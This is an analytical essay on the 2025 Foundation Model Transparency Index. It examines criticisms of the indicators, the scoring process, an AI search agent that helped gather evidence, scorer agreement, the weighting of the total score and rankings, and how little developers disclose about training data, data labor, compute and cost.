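Missing information probably also explains Writer's score on usage data. Writer earned all five points in that subdomain, but according to Wan and colleagues, no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and both Writer and IBM said they lacked information from the businesses that deploy their models. Those businesses may well be the only ones that know, but a reader who sees a score of 100% would reasonably expect the company to have published some usage figures.

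### Complaints about particular questions

The EleutherAI critics thought several questions were bad regardless of the index's purpose. For one, developers had to summarize any government inquiries about the model, and a developer that had received none got no point unless it said so. The critics added that disclosing an inquiry could sometimes be illegal or morally wrong. The 2025 list no longer includes this question, but it has one about the developer's five largest government contracts for the model, which may raise similar problems where the work is secret.

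They also objected to the questions on energy and carbon, because companies that rent computing from a cloud provider may not have the figures. They thought this penalized smaller businesses. The 2025 rule on missing information addresses this complaint, but may be too lenient. IBM's method requires only the number of chip-hours, the chip's power rating and an allowance for overheads. A company that rents chips should know how many hours it used, and it can look up the rest or make a reasonable assumption. AI21 Labs, a startup that trains on other companies' hardware, published an estimate of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours in 2024. Water use is harder to estimate from outside because it varies between data centers, and IBM relied on a measurement from its own.

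The complaint about detecting AI-written text has had less effect. In the 2023 list, a developer earned a point for disclosing any mechanism for detecting content that its model generated. The critics replied that no such mechanism was known to exist for text, and that OpenAI had recently withdrawn its own detector because it didn't work. They worried that the indicator would encourage developers to present ineffective tools as reliable. The team kept the indicator in 2025, with slightly different wording, and seven developers of text models earned the point. The critics' worry still applies, because a developer can earn the point without showing that its mechanisms work.

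The critics also wrote that the index required people to disclose where they live and how much they earn. This is a harsh description of questions about data workers' pay and location, which companies answer for their workforce as a whole. The 2025 version combines pay, location and labor protections in a single indicator, and companies have to name only the countries where at least a quarter of the workers are, so it would be difficult to identify anyone from the answer.

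### The same question, with and without a point

The 2025 indicator on computing hardware requires developers to disclose the type and number of chips they used to train their model. IBM earned the point by disclosing that it had trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta wrote that pre-training had taken 7.38 million hours of chip time, also on H100s, and did not earn the point. Under the indicator's notes, an answer that names the hardware without giving the amount does not qualify. In 2024, Meta had reported the number of chips, 16,000 of an older Nvidia type.

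The scorers applied the rule correctly. Meta's figure in chip-hours could mean 10,000 chips running for about a month or 100,000 running for about three days, so outsiders cannot tell how large a cluster Meta used. But Meta's answer is more useful for estimating the total computing or energy behind a model, because chip-hours measure how much work the hardware did. IBM gave its own chip-hours under a different indicator. Yes-or-no scoring does not allow partial credit, even when an incomplete answer is informative.

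Other decisions to withhold a point depend more on the scorers' judgment. OpenAI earned the point for its policy on retaining and deleting user data, but Anthropic did not. Wan and colleagues explain that Anthropic left it unclear how a deletion request affects the training data for models it is training or will train later. A user who deletes a conversation might reasonably want to know whether a future model will still learn from it.

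## How information is gathered and scored

In August 2025 the index team gave AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that sells language models to businesses, a provisional score of 47. Four months later it published a score of 66. The 19-point difference, the largest in that edition, came from the response stage, when developers see their first scores and can contest them or disclose more. A company's total depends both on what it has disclosed and on how it and the team handle the months before the scores are published.

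### One company's path through the 2025 edition

In late April 2025, the team invited 23 companies to take part. AI21 Labs was eligible because it is a for-profit company that had released a foundation model that year. It accepted and, after consulting the team, named Jamba-1.6 as its flagship model.

AI21 Labs then had four weeks to write its transparency report and could get up to two more on request. The reporting template covered all 100 indicators and, for the first time, included example answers. Companies need the time because different departments hold the facts and someone has to approve their release. In the previous edition, Bommasani and colleagues found that getting lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree was a major obstacle at large companies.

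Over the summer, two members of the team independently scored each answer one or zero. They discussed any differences until they agreed, and wrote a justification for each decision. The team sent AI21 Labs its scored report and gave it a week to make a first reply. Wan and colleagues describe then having long email exchanges and virtual meetings with many of the companies. The team finalized the scores, asked each company to validate its final report, and showed it the publicity material a few days before the release. Stanford HAI announced the results on December 9.

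In 2023 the team chose each company's flagship model, picking the one it considered most prominent or capable. Since 2024, companies that submit reports have named their own, with guidance to consider the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its effect on society. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that they could not confirm these choices, and that a company might pick its most transparent model to raise its score. In 2024 Microsoft named Phi-2 and Mistral named Mistral 7B, both small models with open weights. Neither choice proves that the company was trying to raise its score, but a buyer of Microsoft's main AI products would have learned little about them from a report on Phi-2.

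### Who took part in 2025

| Response to the invitation | Companies | Scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared a report | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer | Yes |
| Did not prepare a report | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | Yes |
| Declined to take part | 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia | No |
| Did not reply | Stability AI, Zhipu AI | No |

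Wan and colleagues count ten companies that did not take part but name only the nine in the table.

The team scored six companies without a report because it thought the edition would be incomplete without them. It chose Anthropic and xAI because they were at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe.

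The paper gives three of the reasons for declining, without naming the companies. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy to prepare a report. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The objection may still be sincere, since some developers told the team in 2024 that they shared much more with their customers than they could publish.

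Declining to take part hurts some companies more than others. In 2024, 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI declined and received no score. In 2025, xAI declined again but was scored anyway and tied for last, while Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, did not appear in the table. The 2025 mean therefore covers seven companies that volunteered and six that the team chose, not all 23, and the missing companies include some of the largest in the industry.

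### Public search and company reports

The first edition used only information that developers had made public by September 15, 2023. Researchers compiled a basic set of documents for each developer and then ran a structured search for each indicator. Each scorer recorded a score, its source, and the reasoning connecting them. Bommasani and colleagues chose this method partly so that others could reproduce their findings. It also meant that no company could avoid a score by refusing to cooperate.

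However, the search was laborious, and it could miss information, as the dispute over BLOOMZ showed. Companies had also written their documents for other purposes, so scorers often had to judge whether a passage answered the question. In 2024 the team therefore asked developers to report the information themselves. The team expected these reports to give fuller and clearer answers with less effort, and developers could use them to publish facts that had never been public.

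Relying on company reports can make a developer's score too low. If a developer did not claim to have disclosed something, the team gave it no point, even if the information was on its website. In 2023, the researchers had several times found published information that satisfied an indicator although the company didn't think it did.

The 2025 edition combined the two methods. For the six companies without reports, the team searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking author did an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek. The team then scored all thirteen reports by the same rules.

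### The search agent

While researchers searched by hand for information on those six companies, the team had an AI agent, which it had built on Anthropic's Claude 4, do the same job. For each indicator, the agent received the definition, the scoring notes and the example answer. It could read PDF files and run up to ten web searches, restricted to sites such as the company's own website and its GitHub and Hugging Face pages. It returned the evidence it found, a list of what was missing, and a suggested score with a justification.

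For each indicator, team members then judged whether the humans or the agent had found more relevant information.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Humans found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model (30) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream (36) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | 8 | 13 |

*Mean number of indicators per company.*

The agent did better overall than the human researchers for five of the six companies and tied with them on Alibaba, at 16 indicators each. Wan and colleagues suggest that the researchers did better on upstream facts because these usually require a close reading of a few long documents, while the agent did better on downstream facts because these are scattered over many policy and help pages.

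The agent also returned irrelevant material that often took expert knowledge to recognize, while the researchers' own errors were mainly omissions. The team checked everything the agent found, merged the useful parts into its reports, and did all the scoring itself. This human review matters especially for Anthropic, whose own model helped collect the evidence about it. The agent found more than the researchers on 13 indicators for Anthropic and less on nine, close to the average for the six companies, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

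We find the result more informative about human search than about AI. Experts who knew the indicators well and had weeks to look still overlooked relevant material on about 13 indicators per company. Wan and colleagues do not report how many of those finds changed a score, and some surely did not. But in 2023 the team had no such agent and relied on manual search for every score, so the complaint that it missed documents for models besides BLOOMZ is quite believable.

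### How often the scorers agreed

The two scorers gave the same initial answer more often in 2025 than in either earlier edition.

| Edition | Decisions | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

Chance inflates these percentages, because two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It is 0 if the scorers agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree.

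The team does not report this figure, so the following estimate is our own calculation. Suppose that both scorers awarded points on 31% of the indicators in 2025. If they had done so at random, both would have awarded the point about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31) and both would have refused it about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). They would then have agreed on roughly 57% of decisions. The actual figure of 89.4% covers about three-quarters of the distance from 57% to 100%:

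(0.894 − 0.572) ÷ (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.75

The estimate assumes that the two scorers were equally generous and treats all companies as one pool. It also assumes that the mean gain of 9.71 points in the response stage is an average over all thirteen companies, because the 31% is the final mean of 40.69 minus that gain. The average probably covers only the seven companies that wrote their own reports, since seven whole-number gains can average 9.71 (68 points in total) and thirteen cannot. If so, the scorers initially awarded at most 35% of the points, and the estimate rises to 0.77. Calculating chance agreement separately for each company lowers it to about 0.72, because chance agreement is higher for companies that earn very few points or nearly all of them.

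Figures in this range are good but not excellent by the usual rules of thumb. The improvement since 2023 also seems real. The earlier papers do not give first scores, so we use the final means for all three editions, which give corrected figures of about 0.68, 0.70 and 0.78. More detailed notes and more uniform answers from the companies are a likely explanation.

Agreement between the two scorers shows that they applied the rules consistently, but both can make the same mistake because they belong to the same team and tend to interpret answers the same way. In the first two editions, for example, scorers usually rounded up when an answer seemed to deserve half a point. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that later editions might use scorers from outside the team, but the 2025 edition again relied on team members. They initially disagreed on an average of between ten and eleven indicators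 per company, and the team settled those disagreements through discussion.

### Corrections and extra effort in the response stage

In 2023 developers had two weeks to contest their scores. In later editions this became a longer negotiation. In 2025 companies updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, with a median of 21. The mean gain was 9.71 points and the median nine, so roughly half of the updates earned a point. Nearly all of the score changes followed from what companies told the team, though it made a few on its own to keep its standards consistent across companies.

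These gains could come from corrected scoring errors or from new disclosures, and Wan and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of the two. If a scorer overlooks a sentence in a company's report and the company points it out, the new score is more accurate. If the company instead adds a figure it had left out, the first score was correct, but the company is now more transparent by the index's definition because the team publishes the final report. We think both kinds of gain are legitimate.

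The harder case is a company that has already disclosed the substance and only learns how to phrase it. It gains a point, but the public learns very little. A competitor that cannot spare anyone for weeks of emails and meetings does not get the same help. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in.

Companies also have an incentive to challenge points they were wrongly denied but not to report points they were wrongly given, so errors like IBM's apparently mistaken point for testing its safeguards are less likely to be corrected. The response stage therefore probably makes scores more accurate overall but also pushes them somewhat too high, especially for the companies that engage most.

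### Why company-prepared reports score higher

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1 points in 2025, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25.0. This 29-point gap has several causes.

The explanation that Wan and colleagues emphasize is new information. A company can put facts in its report that it has never published, such as the structure of its model team, and no outside search could find them. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies with their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% in the model domain and 22% in the downstream domain. The other six companies earned about a quarter as many upstream points as the seven, and a little over half as many in the other two domains. (The paper words these last figures as shares of the available indicators, but only as ratios do they fit the published totals.)

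For the 2024 edition, all 14 developers submitted reports, and facts that had not previously been public raised the average score by 14.2 points. This is about half of the 2025 gap, but the comparison is rough because the indicators have changed a great deal since.

Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its weights or its terms of use. Writing a report should make little difference to these indicators, because the team could have found the items anyway. Companies with their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of these points, and the others earned 3.5. This suggests that companies that write reports are also more open to outsiders, but the test is small. All thirteen companies published a change log and terms of use,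 so the whole difference comes from the other four indicators.

The response stage explains some of the rest of the gap. If the mean gain of 9.71 points applies to the seven companies with their own reports, they averaged about 44 before that stage began. They already led the other six by at least 19 points, so the response stage can account for at most ten points of the gap. Among the other six, only Anthropic and DeepSeek engaged with the team at this stage. Those two averaged 39, and the remaining four averaged 18.

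Companies that wrote reports also had the team's example answers. Wan and colleagues note that almost every answer in IBM's report follows the format of the example. A shared format makes answers easier to compare, and the examples show a company exactly which details earn the point. Mistral and xAI had written their public documents for customers and researchers, who may never have asked for those details.

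We think new information is probably the largest cause, but nobody can say precisely how much of the gap it explains, because the companies chose whether to report. Anthropic and Mistral come closest to a natural experiment, since both wrote reports in 2024 and neither did in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37. But Mistral had also switched from an open flagship model to a closed one, and the team had rewritten most of the indicators.

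Submitting a report does not guarantee a high score. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, but the other four companies that submitted reports averaged 36.5, and Anthropic outscored all four without submitting one. Comparisons between companies that submitted reports and companies that did not therefore require caution. Midjourney's 14 and Meta's 31 both measure what the public can learn, but Meta took the opportunity to add to its record and Midjourney did not.

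### Whether anyone checks the disclosures

As far as the published method shows, nobody systematically checks whether the disclosures are true. The scorers decide whether an answer is specific and complete enough to earn the point. The "validation" before publication is the company's own approval of its report. Wan and colleagues describe no audits, requests for supporting records or comparisons with outside evidence.

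The team accepts only official company communications as sources, reasoning that reports by others, such as the media, might bias the results and lack the company's confirmation. This rule is sensible for deciding what a company has disclosed, but it excludes some evidence that could expose a false answer. For example, a newspaper investigation into a contractor's wages would not affect whether the company earned the point for describing them.

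Outsiders can verify disclosures for some indicators more easily than for others. Anyone can see whether a company has published its model's weights or its terms of use. Outsiders can repeat a test if they have access to the model and the developer has released the code and prompts. But they have almost no way to confirm a company's training costs, the wages it pays or the number of chips it used.

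A company that publishes a false figure risks being contradicted later by an employee or a customer. Publishing figures in a fixed format also makes some errors easier to catch. For example, Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2024 that Writer had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 chip-hours. Running that many chips for that long would produce about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the stated figure. Idle time might explain this mismatch and a similar one in IBM's 2025 report. The team could check such figures against each other in minutes, without access to any company's records.

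## The total score, its weights and the ranking

A developer's total score is the number of indicators on which it earned the point. Let x₁ be 1 if the developer earned the first point and 0 if it did not, and so on down the list. Then:

Total = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

This formula seems to express no opinion about which disclosures matter most. But it is a special case of a weighted sum, in which each indicator has a weight, w, that determines how much it counts:

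Weighted total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

The index sets every indicator's weight, w, to 1, so publishing a change log counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests. These weights are unrelated to the weights inside a model.

Equal weights also favor the subjects for which the team wrote more indicators. The 2025 list has 12 indicators on data acquisition, nine on compute and four on capabilities. Full disclosure about data acquisition therefore earns three times as many points as full disclosure about capabilities, though the team may not think it is three times as important.

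### Counting every subject equally

One alternative is to give each subject the same weight, however many indicators it has. Wan and colleagues publish the figures for a rough version of this, listing the share of points that each company earned in 15 of the larger subjects and the average of those shares. Two pairs of companies swap places when ranked by this average instead of the total score.

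| Company | Published total | Points on the 89 indicators in the 15 subjects | Average of the 15 subjects | Average of all 19 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 41 | 35 | 40% | 42% |
| Amazon | 39 | 35 | 42% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 27 | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 31 | 31 | 37% | 29% |

Amazon gains because it did better in several small subjects. Google earned two more points than Amazon on data acquisition, but that subject has 12 indicators, so two points are only 17% of it. Amazon earned one more point than Google on capabilities, and that point is 25% of the subject.

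The two reversals have different causes, however. The 15 subjects leave out four small ones, which contain 11 indicators on data processing, training methods, accountability, and the model's cost and staffing. Google and Amazon tie on the remaining 89 indicators when each is worth one point, so the new weights decide their order. The omission alone puts Meta ahead of DeepSeek, because it removes five of DeepSeek's points and none of Meta's.

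When all 19 subjects are included and counted equally, both pairs return to their published order, and the other companies keep theirs, except that xAI moves slightly ahead of Midjourney, with which it had tied. The published totals and the paper's text are enough to work out the missing averages. The first edition's ranking was similarly stable. Bommasani and colleagues published averages for 13 large subjects in 2023, and these put the ten developers in the same order as the developers' total scores, apart from two ties caused by rounding.

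Choosing equal weights is still a judgment, but moderate changes to the weights mostly change the order of companies with similar scores, because companies that disclose a lot tend to do so across many subjects.

### Comparing developers without choosing weights

One developer dominates another if it earns every point the other earns and at least one more. The first developer then cannot rank lower than the second under any set of non-negative weights, so the two can be compared without agreeing on weights.

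Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, and 13 that OpenAI did not. OpenAI's two extra points were for its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, and its policy on retaining and deleting user data. OpenAI would rank higher only if those two points outweighed the other 13 combined. If each of the 13 counted as one point, the two would have to average more than 6.5 points each. Somebody who cares mainly about privacy might accept those weights, but few other readers would.

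Google's lead over Amazon is much less secure. Google earned ten points that Amazon lacks, and Amazon earned eight that Google lacks. A reader who gives Amazon's eight just over 25% more weight, on average, than Google's ten would rank Amazon higher. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much, so the two-point gap is weak evidence of which company is more transparent.

### How similar two developers are

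Wan and colleagues also compare companies using the simple matching coefficient, the share of indicators on which two developers get the same result, whether both earn the point or both miss it. For Anthropic and OpenAI the coefficient is 0.85, because both earned the point on 33 of the 100 indicators, both missed it on 52, and only one of them earned it on the other 15.

The number of points each company earned that the other did not can be calculated from the coefficient and the two totals. DeepSeek and Meta, for example, have a coefficient of 0.71, so they differ on 29 indicators. Since DeepSeek's total is one point higher, it must have earned 15 of those points and Meta 14.

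| Companies compared (totals) | Points only the first earned | Points only the second earned | Matching coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (95) and Google (41) | 54 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic (46) and OpenAI (35) | 13 | 2 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) | 9 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Google (41) and Amazon (39) | 10 | 8 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek (32) and Meta (31) | 15 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Midjourney (14) and xAI (14) | 6 | 6 | 0.88 |

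The same calculation shows that IBM dominates nine of the other twelve companies. Only Writer, AI21 Labs and Anthropic earned points that IBM lacks, at most two each. IBM's first place therefore hardly depends on the weights. It does depend on the scoring, but IBM's apparently mistaken point for testing its safeguards makes little difference. Without it, IBM would no longer dominate OpenAI, which also earned that point, but would still lead OpenAI by 59 points.

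A high coefficient means less when both companies have low scores, because indicators that both missed count as matches. Midjourney and xAI each earned 14 of 100 points, so they would match on 72 indicators even if they had no points in common. Their actual coefficient of 0.88 ties with that of DeepSeek and Alibaba as the highest in the 2025 edition. Of the 88 indicators on which Midjourney and xAI match, both earned the point on eight and neither did on 80.

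Bommasani and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, when the three highest coefficients all came from pairs among the four lowest scorers. They pointed out that if every company scored zero, every pair would match perfectly. The figure for Anthropic and OpenAI is better evidence of similar practices, since 33 of OpenAI's 35 points are also Anthropic's. (Why large developers disclose such similar things is a separate question about their incentives.)

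### Objections to the arithmetic

Soon after the first edition came out, critics at EleutherAI objected to how the index distributed its points. They regard access to a model's weights and to its training data as the two most fundamental parts of transparency, but together these were worth three of the 100 points. The index team replied that a developer that releases its weights also earns points for an access protocol, for letting outsiders query the model, and for documenting versions, changes and retirements. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned all five of those points although its weights were private.

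They were right that only one of the six points depended on releasing the weights. Addressing their complaint could also have changed the 2023 ranking. Meta finished first with 54 points and Hugging Face second with 53, but Hugging Face had earned both points for access to training data and Meta neither. If those two indicators had counted double, Hugging Face would have won 55 to 54.

Larger changes in the ranking would require weighting some indicators much more heavily. In 2025, DeepSeek earned one point for releasing its model weights and finished nine points behind Google, whose flagship model is closed. For DeepSeek to pass Google, the indicator for open weights would have to be worth more than ten points. A researcher who wants to run and modify models might well choose that weighting, but this one indicator would then count for more than all nine indicators on compute combined.

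The critics also objected that some questions are really levels of one question. In 2023, a developer could earn one point for describing its model's limitations, another for demonstrating them and a third for letting outsiders evaluate them. The critics said that this gave limitations extra weight and that the paper never discussed the effect. They estimated that the list covered each common part of machine learning research from one to about six or seven times.

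Asking several related questions about one topic gives that topic extra weight in the total score, but it also distinguishes levels of disclosure. In 2025, twelve companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only two of them gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat the tests. A single yes-or-no question would have hidden that difference. Making each of three related questions worth a third of a point could keep the levels without the extra weight, though the totals would be harder to follow.

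The critics also wanted the scorers' disagreements to appear as error bars or lower scores. The published total has no margin of error, but a rough calculation shows how much the disagreements might matter. Suppose that each of the roughly 10.6 initial disagreements per company in 2025 could have gone either way, like the toss of a coin. The standard deviation of a company's total would then be about 1.6 points:

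√(10.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6

If a coin toss settled each disagreement between the two scorers, the uncertainty in the gap between two companies' scores would be about 2.3 points. Google's two-point lead over Amazon and DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta are smaller than this, while Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI is far larger. Discussion presumably settles disagreements better than a coin toss would, so this estimate may overstate the uncertainty from disagreements. But it leaves out mistakes that both scorers made, and false or incomplete answers that they couldn't detect.

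The 2023 paper by Bommasani and colleagues reports that scores rose by an average of 1.25 points for the eight companies that contested them, so the critics' complaint that the team had not reported this change was mostly unfounded. The average gain is smaller than most of the gaps in the ranking but larger than Meta's one-point lead over Hugging Face. One more point for Hugging Face's BLOOMZ, such as the one for naming the owner of its hardware, would have tied it for first place.

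### The case for a simple sum

Bommasani and colleagues defend yes-or-no scoring more fully than they defend equal weights. They argue that giving only one or zero makes scoring simpler and less subjective, and that narrow questions overlap less. They accept that this scoring also discards information, since a developer that barely meets the standard gets the same point as one that far exceeds it. To address this, they divided complex subjects into several narrow questions, which is partly why the critics found so many levels.

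The Foundation Model Transparency Index paper says that anyone who builds an index has to simplify when deciding what to include and how much each item should count. It also acknowledges that indexes can be reductive and overly subjective. The paper says its limitations section will discuss the shortcomings of its weighting, but that section covers yes-or-no scoring and generous marking and doesn't discuss the weights.

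The Foundation Model Transparency Index argues more broadly that a single number turns a vague idea into something the public can discuss and policymakers can use, and that the paper also analyzes the results by domain, subject and indicator. Critics replied that averaging everything into one leaderboard encourages companies to pursue the score. Both points seem right. A newspaper is much more likely to report that Meta scored 31 than to print its results on 19 subjects, and Meta's executives are more likely to notice the single score.

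There is also a practical argument for equal weights, since any other scheme would require the team to justify up to 100 separate numbers and would give companies a reason to lobby over each one. With a simple sum, anyone can check the total by counting. The team can also revise the formula later if it finds the criticism persuasive. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Human Development Index changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, and is still one of the most trusted measures of its kind. However, such changes make one edition harder to compare with the next.

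Readers who reject equal weights can choose their own, because the team publishes every company's result on every indicator. The subject scores alone are enough for a simple version:

- **Risks and safeguards.** On the ten indicators about the model's risks and the measures built into it, Anthropic and OpenAI earned seven points each and Writer earned four. Writer's total is more than double OpenAI's.
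- **Data and computing.** On the 26 indicators about data acquisition, data properties and compute, DeepSeek earned seven points and Anthropic three, although Anthropic's total is 14 points higher.

Readers with a particular interest would do better to use scores like these than the overall ranking. But new weights cannot restore the detail lost in yes-or-no scoring, so readers who want that detail have to go back to the transparency reports.

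### How much IBM raises the average

The mean score is an unweighted average across companies, and one outlier can move it considerably. The 13 totals in 2025 add up to 529, which gives a mean of 40.7. Without IBM's 95, the mean falls to 36.2. The median is OpenAI's 35, and five of the 13 companies scored above the mean.

High scores raise the mean more in the upstream domain, where IBM earned all 34 points. Wan and colleagues report an upstream mean of 9.2 and a median of six. A reader who sees only the mean would think a typical company discloses about 50% more than it does.

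IBM's score also affects one of the project's headline comparisons. Bommasani and colleagues note on the project's website that the mean is still four points higher in 2025 than in 2023. The median, however, fell from 38 to 35. Neither comparison is exact, but the claim that scores remain above their 2023 level depends on using the mean.

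## What developers withhold about data, labor and computing

In the 2025 edition, companies disclosed least about the data, labor and computing that go into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three or fewer of the 34 upstream points, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

### Secrecy across companies and across years

In the 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues called opacity "systemic" when most or all developers withheld the same information, and "sustained" when the information was still missing from one edition to the next. Opacity can be sustained without being systemic, as when one company keeps a figure secret for years while its competitors publish it. It can also be systemic without being sustained, as when nearly every company misses a point in a single edition because the question is new. When it is both, customers have no more open competitor to turn to, and there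 is little reason to expect disclosure to improve on its own. Bommasani and colleagues classed opacity as both systemic and sustained for the copyright status of training data, access to that data, data labor, and the effects of models after release.

The 2025 results show widespread secrecy. IBM and Writer raise the averages considerably, so the table also gives the figures without them.

| Subject in 2025 (indicators) | Mean, all 13 companies | Mean without IBM and Writer | Companies with no points |
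|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 31% | 22% | 3 |
| Data properties (5) | 15% | 5% | 8 |
| Compute (9) | 26% | 12% | 4 |

In 2023 the ten developers earned 20% of the available points for data, 17% for data labor and 17% for compute. The team has since rewritten most of the questions, so a difference of a few points between these scores and later ones doesn't reliably indicate a change in disclosure. Data was still a weak area in both 2023 and the most recent index.

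Developers have been less consistently secretive about computing. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing they had used and on what hardware, though some have since stopped disclosing this.

### Training data

Companies disclose more about where their data came from than about what it contains. AI21 Labs is the extreme case, with 11 of the 12 points for data acquisition and none of the five for data properties. Those five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could assemble it again.

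Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed how much data they used, which is the easiest data property to disclose. The other eight companies did not give even a rough figure. Disclosing the amount earned Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta their only point for data properties.

Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Journalists have reported many deals in which AI developers pay publishers and online platforms for content, but outsiders lack confirmation from developers of which supplier's material went into which model, and on what terms. A writer whose publisher has signed a deal can't easily tell from the news whether a model used the writer's work, or how much the publisher received for it.

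The index now covers copyright less than it used to. The 2024 edition listed copyright status as a lasting gap in disclosure, but none of the 100 indicators for 2025 covers it directly. Wan and colleagues suggest that later editions may include more on companies' copyright policies.

Few developers give outsiders access to their training data, which is the clearest example of secrecy that is both widespread and lasting. In 2023, two of the ten flagship models, BLOOMZ and Stability AI's image generator, came with their training data. In 2025, IBM earned the points for outside access and for replicability. Based on the published scores, Writer is the only other company that could have earned either.

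Even developers that publish a model's weights usually withhold details of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source AI. Mozilla also describes an exception, a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code. The consortium is publicly funded and has no shareholders, so its example is weak evidence of what a company would find profitable.

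### The people who write and label the data

The 2023 and 2024 editions had seven indicators on data workers. They covered whether the developer used data workers, who employed them, which outside firms supplied them, and their location, wages, instructions and protections. The 2025 list has three: the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to workers, and a combined indicator for pay, location and protections. Data labor therefore counts for less than half as much of the score as before, and a developer can no longer earn a point for disclosing wages alone.

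Labor was one of three areas in which companies disclosed the most new information in 2024. Wan and colleagues write that several companies did this by stating that they used no human labor to create training data, which earned points because the index gives credit for absent practices. They don't say how many points these statements added. If four companies had gone from zero to all seven labor points, the average across the 14 companies would have risen by two points (4 × 7 ÷ 14), out of a total rise of 21 between the two editions. Even if all 14 had done so, labor would explain only a third of the rise.

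Such denials were therefore probably a small part of the overall gain in 2024, but they may have been a large part of the gain on labor. If so, the public learned much less about working conditions than the scores suggest.

A developer can truthfully deny using human labor while still depending on it. IBM denied acquiring new data from human workers, but it trained partly on synthetic data from other models, and people very likely wrote or rated answers to train at least some of those models. IBM's report doesn't cover these people, and IBM may know nothing about them. More developers will be in this position as they train more on the output of other models.

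Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points for data acquisition, the subdomain that includes labor, so they disclosed nothing about labor that met the standard. OpenAI earned one point in the subdomain.

The industry still uses human labor, and companies such as Turing and Mercor now supply it with human-made data. Wan and colleagues note that developers may use such data to correct a model's risky behavior, which can require workers to read or write disturbing material.

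### Computing, energy and cost

Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, the owner of the computers they trained on. Large technology companies can earn this point easily because they usually train on their own computers. On the other compute indicators, the 11 companies besides IBM and Writer earned a combined five of 88 available points. DeepSeek earned three of those five by disclosing its hardware, the length of its training run, and how it divided computing among its teams.

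Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of CO2 equivalent in "location-based" emissions, which depend on how the local grid generates its electricity. It also reported "market-based" emissions of zero, because it matches all its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy. Both figures can be correct, but the first is more useful for judging the training run's effect on the atmosphere. The usefulness of the second depends on how much new renewable generation Meta's purchases caused.

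Meta published no energy total that earned the point, but anyone can estimate one from its 7.38 million hours of chip time, on chips that draw up to 700 watts:

7,380,000 hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 5,170 megawatt-hours

This figure leaves out cooling and other overheads. It is nearly nine times the energy IBM's chips used, measured the same way. Dividing the 1,999 tons by this figure gives about 0.39 tons per megawatt-hour, close to the average for the American grid, so Meta's numbers are at least consistent with each other.

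Some companies have published the environmental impact of an average exchange with their model. That figure leaves out training, and nobody can calculate a total from it without knowing the number of exchanges, which most companies also keep secret.

Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM reported a total of $10 million for Granite 3 8B, and Writer reported around $7–8 million for its model.

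| Part of the cost | IBM | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | $4 million | None listed |
| Experiments, research and post-training | $4 million | About $1.5 million |
| Main training run | $2 million | $6 million (listed as "compute") |

IBM's figure of $2 million for the main run is fairly consistent with its other answers. Divided by the 832,102 hours of chip time IBM reported, it comes to about $2.40 an hour, a plausible price for renting that type of chip. The comparison with Writer is less reliable because neither company lists salaries and Writer probably counted its data work elsewhere or left it out, since it can hardly have spent nothing on data.

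Wan and colleagues consider cost especially important because investors and customers need it to judge whether a model will earn back what its developer spent, and because it is very hard for outsiders to estimate. The two published figures are little help with the models that matter most to this question, which probably cost far more. Wan and colleagues also compared their results with estimates by the research group Epoch AI and found that developers disclosed the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most of it.

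### The developers' reasons

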